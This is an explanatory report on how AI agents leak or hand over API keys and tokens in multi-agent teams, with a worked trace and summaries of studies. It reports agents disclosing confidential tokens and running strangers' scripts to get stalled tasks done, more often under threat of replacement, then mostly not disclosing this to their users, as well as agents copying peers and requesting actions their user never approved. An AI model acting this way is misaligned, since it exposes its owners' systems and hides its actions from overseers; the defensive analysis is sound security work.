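# Security risks when AI agents share credentials and API keys with one another

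## Credentials, AI agents and why agents pass keys to one another

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, over many steps. To do useful work, agents need other services, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a cloud provider. Most of these services require a credential, which is a secret that proves a right of access, such as a password, API key or token. When several agents work together, one often has a credential that another lacks, and the quickest solution is to send it in a message. The receiver can then usually do everything the sender could do with it, for as long as the credential works.

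*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and feeds the results back to it. The loop lets an agent try another route when it meets an obstacle, where a simpler program would stop with an error. This ability accounts for much of an agent's usefulness and much of the trouble with credentials.

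### Keys, tokens and the text a model reads

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to gain access, and it typically works until someone cancels it. Tokens tend to be shorter-lived. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting programs access, the owner of an account approves a request, a server issues an access token, and the program presents that token instead of the owner's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The holder does not have to prove its identity. Most API keys work the same way in practice.

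Each credential has a scope, which is the list of actions and resources it permits. For example, a token might let a program read a company's code but not change it. Tokens can also expire. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds. If a program requests something outside its token's scope, the server refuses with an "insufficient_scope" error and may name the scope required.

A model can repeat a key because of how it receives text. Its context window is the text it can read at a given moment, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, messages from other agents, files and tool results. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a developer article from a company that sells login software, explains that the model receives all of this text in the same way. The model has no built-in marker that separates a secret string from a public one. It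 also has to be good at reproducing strings exactly in order to edit code.

Developers put keys in that window surprisingly often. In an example from Auth0, an assistant sends push notifications through a service that requires a key. The developer assumes the model needs the key because it calls the service, and pastes the key into the model's standing instructions. No error appears and no log records the exposure. From then on, a user can ask for the key, or an attacker can plant a request for it in a document that the model will read (a prompt injection). Adding a line such as "never reveal this token" lowers the odds of a leak but doesn't rule one out, because models usually follow instructions but not always. Reid and colleagues cite tests on a related task, summarising meetings among several parties, in which agents leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy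 instructions. Those tests involved private facts rather than API keys, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well such a line would protect a key.

An agent can use a key without the model reading it. The harness can hold the key on the same machine and attach it to a request after the model has chosen an action.

### A team of four agents

A team of AI agents might maintain a web application. A coordinator divides each task among the other agents and collects their results. A researcher reads the web. A coder writes to the repository, which stores the project's source code and history. A deployer releases finished software to the servers that customers use.

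The team has three credentials. The researcher uses a search-service key, and the search company charges for each query. The coder uses a repository token that can read and write code in this project only. The deployer uses a cloud deployment key, which can start, change and delete servers. The coordinator has no credential of its own.

A thief with the search key could run up a bill. The repository token would let the thief alter the product, and the deployment key would let the thief take it offline. Agents with less dangerous keys tend to be more exposed to untrusted text. The researcher constantly processes pages that strangers wrote, while the deployer mostly reads messages from its teammates. If the deployment key ever reaches the researcher's context window, the team's most dangerous credential will be in the same context as those strangers' text, which is the least trustworthy text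 the team handles.

### Copying, delegating and acting on request

Suppose the coder has finished a repair that needs to run on a server, and only the deployer has the means to run it there. The deployer can help in three quite different ways, though people would loosely call any of them "giving the coder access".

The deployer can copy the credential by sending the coder the deployment key itself. The coder can then release software, but it can also delete every server, today or next week, and forward the key to the researcher. The deployer cannot take the key back. Somebody has to revoke it, which means making it stop working at the cloud provider, and that locks out the deployer too. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, add that a long-lived bearer token works outside the original agent, session and company, so a copy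 that leaves the team still works.

An agent can delegate a limited right to another agent. A coding agent, for example, might receive a new token that permits releases to one test server for one hour. It can act freely within those limits until the token expires. If this is a bearer token, the coding agent can still pass it on, but whoever gets it has the same limits. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority this way at every handover. For this to work, the cloud provider has to offer tokens whose permissions can be narrowed, and somebody has to decide in advance who may issue them.

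Alternatively, the deployer can run the release itself when asked and report the result. The coder receives no credential and has to ask again the next time. The risk then moves to the deployer's judgement, because the coder may ask for something that neither it nor its user has any right to. Security engineers call a program that grants such a request a confused deputy. HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem* points out that agents in a chain often act with their own permissions and not with those of the user who made the request. Kenney and colleagues warn that an agent holding no secret can still set off a destructive operation that the system has authorised.

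The distinction also determines what counts as a leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills, the packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It defines a leak as any exposure of a credential, whether by accident or theft, to a recipient that the skill's stated function neither declares nor requires. By that standard, the copied deployment key is a leak even if both agents belong to one company and no harm results, because the coder needed a release, not the key.

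### Three settings, and why keys move in each

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by how much common authority they are under: one organisation, several organisations with agreed rules, or nobody in particular. Agents pass keys to one another in all of these settings, for somewhat different reasons.

The example team has the simplest setup, a coordinator with subordinate agents under one owner. Commercial coding tools already start worker agents this way, although Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found deliberate coordination between agents rare outside coding. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes one trial outside coding, at the British environment department, in which a central orchestrator directed specialist agents on policy analysis, with a human approval step. In another experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set 45 agents to find security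 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, all of them shared a forum, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on their findings.

When one person owns all the agents, keys usually spread through shared configuration. The owner sets up the whole team, and the easiest way is to give every agent the same settings. Many agent frameworks steer developers towards keeping API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from the program that started it. If one program launches all four agents without filtering those values, the researcher has the deployment key as soon as it starts, without any agent having requested or sent it.

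In the next setting, the cooperating agents have different owners. The coder might belong to a contractor and the deployer to the contractor's client. *Agents of Chaos* describes a small example. Each agent had its own human owner, machine and email account, and the agents interacted with people and one another on a private server on Discord, a group-chat service. Convenience is much of the reason agents pass keys in this setting. Proper access for the contractor's agent may require a new account and approval from a busy person at another company, whereas pasting a key takes one message. Kenney and colleagues say that people commonly paste API keys into chat windows, and object that the copy ends up in systems built to retain what they receive. The objection is stronger between two companies, because the client may be unable to inspect the contractor's records or erase them.

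On open platforms, such as the well-known Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents meet strangers with whom they share no owner or contract. An agent has little reason to give a stranger a key unless its own task has stalled and the stranger offers to finish it. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that this happened in an experiment by the company AE Studio, where agents gave tokens to peer agents to get stalled tasks done. Prolonged contact may also make agents less cautious. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a Moltbook-style platform with thousands of agents over a simulated month and found more privacy violations in longer social exchanges than in single ones. They measured private information in general, so the result applies to API keys only by analogy.

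Tasks also get blocked outside open platforms. The OAuth refusal described above can give an agent the exact name of the permission it lacks, and in a team of four the agent may well know which teammate has it. A blocked agent can also do damage without a teammate. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which an assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine instead, and leaked live passwords.

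Better planning would prevent some of these blockages, but probably not all. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of how to do that for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. If an owner sets scopes tightly, some legitimate work will stall, and each stall is an occasion to borrow a key, but with looser scopes each borrowed key gives access to more.

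### What can go wrong

The most obvious harm is misuse by an outsider. A thief with a token that grants broad access can read and delete data, publish under the owner's name or run programs on the owner's servers. Getting one may not take much skill. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents disclose credentials to illegitimate destinations and found leaks consistently across all seven models, including when the user had never asked the agent to log in anywhere.

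An agent can also exceed its user's permissions without an outsider being involved or anyone intending it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a summary of a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reuses an administrator's token from an earlier job and opens restricted personnel data. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that a secret an agent has captured can persist in its memory and reappear in later plans.

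Sharing credentials also makes actions harder to attribute. A service's log typically records which credential was used for a request. If all four agents use the deployment key and one of them deletes a database, the log records the key but not which agent used it. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the reasons an organisation may be unable to trace an agent's action to an accountable person. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies named accountability gaps and privilege escalation as risks in their May 2026 guidance on AI agents.

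Unexpected bills are a more mundane problem. The search company charges the key's owner for every query, whoever sends it, so the bill can grow even if nobody steals the key. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares one daily pool of API credits. Each agent uses credits freely, because holding back would only slow its own task. The credits run out well before the reset, and all the agents have to stop, even those that used very little.

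## Tracing where a credential travels in a team of agents

To limit these harms, the owner of a team of agents first has to know where each credential goes. The team's configuration determines only where a credential starts. As the agents work, they copy text from one place to another, including any keys it contains. This happens in routine jobs, even when there is no attacker and no agent asks another for a secret.

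Kenney and colleagues split the path of a leaked key into five stages. Somebody introduces the key into text that a model reads, the surrounding systems copy it, something later triggers a disclosure, somebody uses the key, and it keeps working outside the system it came from. A map of leakage covers the first two stages, which happen before any misuse and mostly on machines the owner controls.

### Listing credentials, entry points and channels

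The owner needs to list the team's credentials, the places where each one can enter a context window, and the channels that carry text out of that window.

For each credential, the owner should write down its scope, its expiry date, the agents that need it and the agents that can read it. Often more agents can read a credential than need it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined 12 agent systems built for security testing. In 11 of them, an attacker who had taken over a worker agent could reach secrets such as API keys and the logs of earlier jobs, although the worker needed none of this. The designers of one system put the worker and the coordinator in separate isolated environments but gave both the same internal key.

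Credentials that no task mentions are easy to forget. The example team's three credentials, for instance, don't include the key its harness uses to pay for the AI model. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of weaknesses in the agent software OpenClaw, notes that installations often keep keys for model providers, messaging services and plugins in one place.

An entry point is anywhere a credential first becomes text that a model reads. It may be the agent's standing instructions, a user's message, a file that the agent opens, or the output of a program. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools), of which 2,117 were still valid. An agent that opens such a file to repair a broken connection reads the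 key along with the settings.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels. The table applies this list to the example team. The last column follows *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which sorts the same channels by the form in which they carry a value.

| Channel | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The coder tells the coordinator that a request failed | Free text |
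| Shared memory | The coordinator saves a progress note for the team | Named fields |
| Tool arguments | The researcher sends a query to the search service | Named fields |
| Tool results, including program output | A script returns an error to the coder | Mixed |
| Logs | The harness records each step and the model's visible reasoning | Free text |
| Files the team produces | The coder writes a test report | Mixed |
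| Final answers | The coordinator replies to the user | Free text |

How a credential is stored determines how to search for it. A program can check a named field directly, but in free text the value may be anywhere in a sentence. Products differ, so owners should check how the product they use stores data. The memory in Anthropic's tools, for example, consists of ordinary files in which an agent can write any text.

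A shared skill needs three entries on the map. An agent reads the skill's instructions when it loads the skill, and it reads the output of the skill's scripts when it runs them. A skill can also be a file the team has produced. If the coder writes a new skill with a key inside, every agent that installs it gets the key.

Shared memory is designed to spread text widely. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* reproduces an instruction that the company adds automatically, which tells the agent to check its memory before doing anything else and to record its progress because its context window might be reset at any moment. This is sensible for long jobs, but it also means that a single careless note can reach every later session that uses the same memory. Anthropic writes that Claude "usually refuses" to save sensitive information, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee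 to strip such data before the file is written. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) traces the underlying problem to agents storing whatever helps with their task, with no mechanism to separate what is safe to share from what is not.

Software can write credentials to logs without a model being involved. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a platform, CoralOS, that put each agent's secret in the web address the agent connected to. By default, the platform logged every address, including the secret. The researchers took a working secret from the logs within 138 milliseconds of a session's start, though this one came from a line where the agent's program had printed its environment variables. They could use it to open the agent's session as if they were the agent.

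Final answers are the channel owners are most likely to check already, but searching them for one exact string can miss a credential. In a test in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a coding assistant had a previous user's password in its context window. When asked for help with a program that reads database addresses, the assistant declined to share another user's credentials, but then used the real password as an example while explaining how to encode special characters. The test caught the plain password but would have missed the encoded version alone, which anyone could have decoded.

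### Following the repository token

Suppose the coder runs a script from a shared skill to send a finished repair to the repository. The harness keeps the repository token in an environment variable, so the script can use the token without the model reading it. The script also tries to update a library in another project. The token's scope does not cover that project, so the repository service rejects the update with an "insufficient_scope" error. The coder then reruns the script in debug mode, which prints the whole request, including the header that contains the token.

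| What happens | New copies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The script saves the request in a debug log on the coder's machine | Debug log | 1 |
| The harness passes the printed request to the model and records the step | Coder's context window, coder's session log | 3 |
| The coder sends the coordinator a summary that quotes the failed request | Coordinator's context window, coordinator's session log | 5 |
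| The coordinator saves the summary so that work can resume later | Shared memory | 6 |
| The researcher, asked to look up the error, reads the shared memory first | Researcher's context window, researcher's session log | 8 |

If each place is counted once, the team now has eight copies of the credential besides the original. The researcher agent, which reads strangers' web pages, has two of them but needed only the name of the error.

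If the researcher pastes the whole error into a search, the search company receives a ninth copy of the credential. If the team rents its AI models, the harness also sends all three context windows to the model provider, whose retention policy determines how long those copies last. The deployer will make two more copies when it reads the shared memory before its next job.

The table also shows how much each remedy would achieve. If the script had printed the header's name and hidden its value, none of the eight copies would exist. A filter on the coder's message would have prevented five of them, and a filter on what the coordinator writes to memory would have prevented three. A filter on the team's final answer would have prevented none. Deleting the note afterwards leaves seven copies. Only revoking the token makes every copy useless at once.

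The coder could have debugged the script almost as easily with the value hidden in the debug output, because the error named the missing permission. Hiding the value can make other faults harder to find. If somebody had pasted the token with a stray space at the end, a log with the value hidden would not show the space. The script could still print the token's length, which would reveal the extra character without exposing the token.

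### How printed text reaches the model

The token leaked through a script that printed too much, which appears to be the most common way that skills expose credentials. A program prints text to a stream called standard output. Programmers are used to being the only ones who read this stream, on their own screens, but an agent's harness collects it and adds it to the model's context window as the result of the action. Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills* explains that the code of a skill's script never enters the context window, while its output does, including specific error messages. A key in a script can therefore stay out of the model's context until the script prints it.

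*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measured how often this happens. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026, and searched their instructions and code for suspicious handling of credentials. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate six times in a sealed test environment stocked with uniquely marked fake credentials, three times on ordinary requests and three times with malicious instructions planted in the material the skill read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that still looked suspicious and cleared 907 because those skills had declared the credential transfer and needed it.

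That left 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. In 437 of these skills the issues came from developers' negligence, and the other 83 skills were malicious. The study attributes 73.5% of vulnerabilities to debug logging, but that percentage covers only the issues that came from negligence (1,007 of 1,371). Those 1,007 issues are 59% of the total.

One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token, the longer-lived credential with which a program obtains new access tokens. A user or an attacker could then simply ask the agent for the tokens in the output. The study sorts the remaining negligent issues into three patterns:

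- **Credentials written into the skill itself** (249 issues in 107 skills). Everyone who downloads the skill gets the key. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI-assisted development in their code history.
- **Insecure storage or transfer** (110 issues in 77 skills). Scripts passed credentials on the command line or in web addresses, where other programs and logs can pick them up.
- **Leftover files** (5 issues in 5 skills). One skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that any program on the machine could read.

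The malicious skills fall into six further patterns. The most common were remote control of the user's machine (176 issues) and disguised code (116), which attackers often combined. Credential theft, through fake login prompts or by reading environment variables, accounted for 28 issues. The others were sending data out, hijacking computing power and keeping access to the machine.

Of the affected skills, 76.3% could be caught only by reading their instructions and code together, which may be the biggest difficulty in mapping where credentials travel. A script might accept a key and forward it, which looks harmless until one reads the instruction that tells the agent which key to supply. A scanner that searches only the code would miss the connection. Even after developers removed keys from their published skills, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies. A team that corrects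 a shared skill therefore also has to find the copies its agents have already installed.

The 3.1% figure comes from one marketplace and counts published skills, whether or not anybody uses them. It is probably too low, since the code analysis covered only two programming languages and didn't follow a credential from one variable to another. However, a printed token in these tests often got no further than the user's own agent. For a person working alone, it would take a second mistake to spread the token further, but in a team the coder could pass it to other agents in an ordinary progress report.

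### What agents pass on in messages and memory

*AgentLeak* tested how much agents include in such reports. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive items and needed three of them. An agent booking an appointment, for instance, needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. The researchers ran every scenario on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. After discarding 21 incomplete runs, they had 4,979 traces (full records of what happened). Each trace covers the same task done twice, once by a single agent and once by a coordinator with one worker.

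An item counted as a violation whenever it appeared in a channel where the task did not require it, even if the recipient was another agent on the team. By that standard, the two-agent team leaked data through messages between agents in 68.8% of traces, through shared memory in 46.7% and through final outputs in 27.2%. The single agent leaked more often in its final outputs, at 43.2%, but the two-agent team spread more data internally.

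In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, the final output was clean but the messages or memory contained a violation, so checking only outputs would have missed it. The paper reports that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all traces, including those with no leak. Of the traces that leaked anywhere, output-only audits would miss about 60%. In a separate test, a filter on final outputs cut the leak rate in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31%.

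The ranking of channels is more reliable than the exact percentages. Messages leaked more than final outputs for all five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.1% against 3.3%) to Mistral Large (96.2% against 47.5%). But in a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but messages there leaked in 69.3% of traces even without attacks. The choice of scenarios seems a likelier explanation. All five models date from 2024, and each team had two agents, so the rates in a current team of four could be quite different.

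These figures may apply only partly to credentials. The sensitive items that the paper lists include diagnoses, identity numbers, account details, salaries and legal correspondence, but not passwords, API keys or tokens. The paper also classifies 82% of the leaks as paraphrases, such as a mention that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnostic code. A paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis, but a key works only if it is copied exactly. The closest thing to a key in the experiment was a unique marker string, and exact copies of markers made up only 8% of classified leaks.

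On the other hand, a coding agent reporting a failed login has some reason to quote the login, whereas an agent that books appointments has no reason to mention a diagnosis. *AgentLeak* is good evidence that agents tell their teammates more than the task requires, but it doesn't give a leak rate for keys, which could be lower or higher.

In the same paper's sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put unneeded data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of cases, and into logs even more often. Tool arguments deserve particular attention because they often leave the company, as the researcher's search query did. Every trace with a leak in shared memory also had one in a message or the final output. In teams like these, an owner short of time could check messages first and still find most of the leaks. The owner would still need to clean the memory, because agents read it in the next session.

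### What a finished map shows

A finished map lists, for every credential, the agents that need it, the places where it can become readable text, and every place a copy can reach from there. For each place, the map records who can read the copy, how long it lasts and who can delete it. The map should also include outside companies that might receive a copy. The repository token's entry would list the one agent that needs it, the eight places in the table, and the search company and model provider as possible recipients.

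The map should also connect credentials to actions, so that the owner can tell which agent used the token to change a file. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found almost no work on auditing which credential permitted which action. More detailed logs could help fill this gap, but credentials can also spread through logs. Kenney and colleagues suggest removing login headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses from the logs, while keeping an identifier for the connection, the decision to allow or refuse the request, and a reference number that links related entries.

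An owner can check the map with a canary credential, a fake one planted to reveal leaks. The owner gives the coder a fake repository token, runs some ordinary jobs, and searches every machine and service for the string and its common encodings. The owner should make some of those jobs fail. The traced token got out only because a request failed and the coder switched on debugging, so a test in which every job succeeded would have missed the leak.

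The clearest sign of a missed channel is a canary in a place that the map doesn't connect to its source. Another is an agent that succeeds at something for which it has no credential. For example, if the deployer's cloud provider records a request from the researcher's machine, the deployer's key must have reached that machine. A map without entries for error messages, retries and crash reports is also suspect, because it probably describes how the team is supposed to work rather than how it actually works. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from a nonprofit security organisation, names two other places to look: logs of traffic between agents and their tools, and debug traces.

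Some channels contain text that the owner can't read. Several AI companies return a model's detailed reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness stores it with the rest of the session. Developers have published these session logs without knowing what the encrypted parts contained, and searching the logs for a known key would not have found a copy in the encrypted text. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered the hidden text and found 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*).

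## Why agents give credentials to other agents that ask for them

The repository token in the earlier example spread by accident, but agents also hand over credentials when asked, sometimes against their owner's explicit instructions. An agent may do this for four main reasons: it puts finishing its task ahead of keeping the secret, follows the example of other agents, fails to recognise the secret, or misjudges who is entitled to give it orders. The right remedy depends on the cause. For instance, a warning label on a key should help an agent that doesn't recognise secrets, but it may do little to stop one that trades the key for something it needs for its task.

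### A repair in exchange for a token

The most direct evidence is an experiment by AE Studio, which the AI Alignment Foundation published in November 2026 as *AI agents give up their secrets under the influence of swarms*. AE Studio ran it over two days as an internal hackathon, so the results are preliminary. According to 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, nine coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service. They also had an access token, which their instructions labelled confidential and forbade them to disclose.

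The coding agents could look for help on a message board. In some runs, this was an ordinary question board that contained the repair. In the others, the board belonged to 24 other agents, who offered the same repair only if the coding agent first posted its token and ran a setup script.

| What the coding agent did | Ordinary board (43 runs) | Board with conditions (181 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the token | 2% | 15% |
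| Ran the script | 0% | 24% |

The 2% is a single run, so one more disclosure would have doubled it. The 15% is about 27 runs.

The disclosure rate varied widely by model. DeepSeek V4 Flash posted the token in 68% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol refused in all 50 of its runs. The overall rate of 15% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular model, and it may depend heavily on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The 68% and 4% figures would both fit about 25 runs per model, with 17 disclosures by DeepSeek V4 Flash and one by GPT-5.6 Sol, though the actual counts may differ. If those runs are among the 181, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 17 of the 27 disclosures, and all the other models together posted the token in only about 6% of their runs.

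24 Канал names GLM-5.3 as another large source of leaks and notes that it and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less than many leading commercial models. If the owner of the example team saves money by running the researcher on a cheap model, the agent that reads the most text from strangers may also be the one most likely to give them credentials.

The experiment's title attributes the disclosures to swarm influence, but the comparison between the boards doesn't establish that. Only one board required a token in exchange for the repair, and that board also had 24 agents making the offer. A single web page with the same requirement might have collected just as many tokens. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare runs in which one agent makes the offer with runs in which 24 do, keeping all other conditions the same.

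The stranger's script may be more dangerous than the request for the token. An agent that refuses to post its token can still leak it by running the script, if the script inherits the token as an environment variable. An owner who counted only posted tokens would miss this kind of leak.

Few agents volunteered what they had done. Of 43 agents that gave up the token, eight told their user without being asked, and the rest admitted it only when asked directly. Agents ran scripts 117 times and volunteered this 15 times, but when the researchers asked, they admitted to 109 of the 117 runs. (These totals are higher than the table implies, so they must include further runs.) An owner can easily have the harness ask each agent, at the end of a job, whether it disclosed a credential or ran code from outside. This won't catch everything, since agents did not admit to eight of the script runs even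 when asked.

### Pressure to finish the task

Agents in AE Studio's experiment had an incentive to disclose credentials because the board offered a repair they needed. The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that were not threatened.

Udinmwen calls this a doubling, though the increase is closer to 1.8 times. More importantly, the figures cover only running the script, and 24 Канал gives none for posting the token. The result doesn't measure whether pressure also leads agents to give up credentials, but it makes this plausible, since running the script and posting the token are both risky shortcuts to the same goal.

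Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.1 Sol faced the same broken service and never posted the token. A good test would vary how much agents need help, for example by giving half of them a fault they can easily repair alone. If pressure drives disclosure, that half should post the token less often.

Owners can give a stuck agent an acceptable alternative, such as stopping to report the obstacle or asking a named person for help. This takes away some of the independence that makes agents useful, and a person who has to answer every small question may start approving requests without reading them. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the agent lacks a permission, since that is when it is most likely to borrow a key.

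### Following other agents

Agents also disclose private information when they have no task and nobody has asked for it. Priyanshu and colleagues populated a simulated social platform with 2,533 agents, whose personalities came from real introductions on Moltbook. Each agent had an invented human owner and a file of about 97 private facts about the owner, on subjects from health to housing. For 25 simulated days the agents posted, replied and voted as they liked. An AI model then compared all 111,209 posts and replies with the files. About 2,500 of them, a little over 2%, disclosed something private.

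A reply disclosed private facts 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, but only 1.6% of the time when it had not. The researchers interpret this difference as social contagion, but some of it may come from the topic. Disclosure rates ranged from under 2% in communities about agents' memory and tools to over 16% in the community for introductions, where one personal detail tends to follow another whether or not the agents influence each other. The paper compares replies across the whole platform, so it can't separate these causes. Comparing replies within a single community would separate them better.

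In a second experiment, the researchers put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the platform. They prepared five versions of the copy. One was unchanged, and the other four had extra posts in which fictitious agents casually disclosed details about their owners. The researchers placed these posts in one, three, five or all 124 communities and gave them enough artificial votes to put them at the top. Seven models from OpenAI and Google each completed 1,000 runs of 10 to 50 actions.

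The OpenAI models had a violation rate of 45.30% here, compared with 19.95% on CIMemories, an earlier test that uses single exchanges. The difference is good reason to distrust short tests of a model that will work among other agents for weeks. It is weaker evidence that the other agents caused the higher rate, because the two tests set different tasks and a longer session gives an agent more opportunities to disclose something. For most models, the rate rose with the number of actions. The paper doesn't break down the results by the number of planted posts, which would show more directly whether more bad examples led to more disclosures. Priyanshu and colleagues also treat their counts as an upper bound, because an AI model judged what was a violation.

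It is unclear how far this applies to credentials. Names and other identifying details leaked most often, in 1,496 posts and replies. Financial and legal facts leaked least, probably because few of the communities gave agents a reason to mention them. API keys would rarely come up in small talk either, but they do come up in work channels where agents help one another with failed logins. If one agent has already pasted a key there, the next agent has an example to follow. Contagion would be a concern in such a channel, though these experiments didn't test one.

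Other research suggests that models follow a group. Priyanshu and colleagues cite experiments in which models moved their answers towards a consensus even when it was plainly wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. But the foundation adds that an agent was unlikely to find the others' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers' example may have served mainly to justify what it was already doing.

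Agents don't seem to need long acquaintance with another agent before giving it credentials. AE Studio's agents dealt with strangers on a board, and some gave up the token within a single job. An attacker could also build trust gradually and exploit it later. *Earn-then-Exploit* (2026) studies this approach, but the trust is built through web content rather than messages from other agents, so its results are more relevant to the example team's researcher than to its deployer.

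### Failing to recognise a secret

This explanation fits accidental leaks, such as the debug output in the earlier example, better than it fits disclosure on request. Some of AE Studio's agents posted the token even though they knew from their instructions that it was confidential.

An agent may refuse one kind of request for a secret but reveal it in response to another. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with AI agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but it sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked it to forward the message and didn't mention the number.

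A human made the request in that case, but a teammate agent could get the same result without bad intent. If the coder asks the deployer for its deployment key, the deployer may refuse because of the word "key", but it might share its configuration file to let the coder compare settings, and that file may contain the same key. An owner who tests agents should therefore include requests for files and logs that happen to contain a credential, as well as requests for the credential itself.

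In half of the runs on their frozen copies of the platform, Priyanshu and colleagues instructed agents not to disclose private information. If agents disclosed secrets only because they didn't know what was private, this instruction should prevent most disclosures.

| Model | Leaking posts and replies without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
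| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

The instruction worked well for GPT-5 and badly for the other two models. Because these figures are counts, part of the reduction could also come from agents writing less. Much of GPT-5's original disclosure may well have come from misunderstanding what its owner wanted, but most of the disclosure by the other two must have had another cause. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, but AE Studio also found a wide gap between models, even though every model it tested had been told to keep the token secret.

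An instruction not to disclose keys is still worth including, because it takes almost no effort to add and helps some models a great deal. It also makes later tests easier to interpret, since ignorance of the rule can't explain why an agent disclosed a key after a clear warning.

### Misjudging who may give orders

An agent can recognise that a credential is secret and still believe the requester is entitled to it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* complied with requests from people who were not their owners. A teammate's request is harder to judge than a stranger's, because agents on a team are usually supposed to act on one another's messages.

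*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) proposes that an agent ask three separate questions about such a request: who sent it, what evidence supports its claims, and whether the user has permitted the action it requests. For example, a user might ask an agent to draft an event brief but reserve the decision to publish it. Another agent then offers to check the facts, reports that they are correct, and asks for immediate publication. Even if that agent is who it claims to be and the facts are right, the user still hasn't approved publication.

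Boots tested how well Qwen3-4B, a small open model, keeps these questions apart in 1,260 simulated episodes. The model played a coordinator that prepared a short brief with the help of other agents. Another copy played a peer that tried to mislead the coordinator. The coordinator could see a record of what the user had approved. The table shows how often the coordinator requested an action the user had not approved when the peer encouraged it.

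| Change between the two conditions | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The peer claims an official role | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The peer appeals to an earlier, limited agreement | 26 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The coordinator sees where each report came from | 38 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| The coordinator gets help checking evidence and permission, instead of only the reports' origins | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |

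In the test of official roles, the coordinator handled evidence much better than permission. It never marked a claim as verified when the proof was missing, whether or not the peer claimed a role. But it requested the unapproved action in every case in the first row, even though its brief was correct. An agent with the same weakness could carefully check a teammate's story and hand over the key because the story was true.

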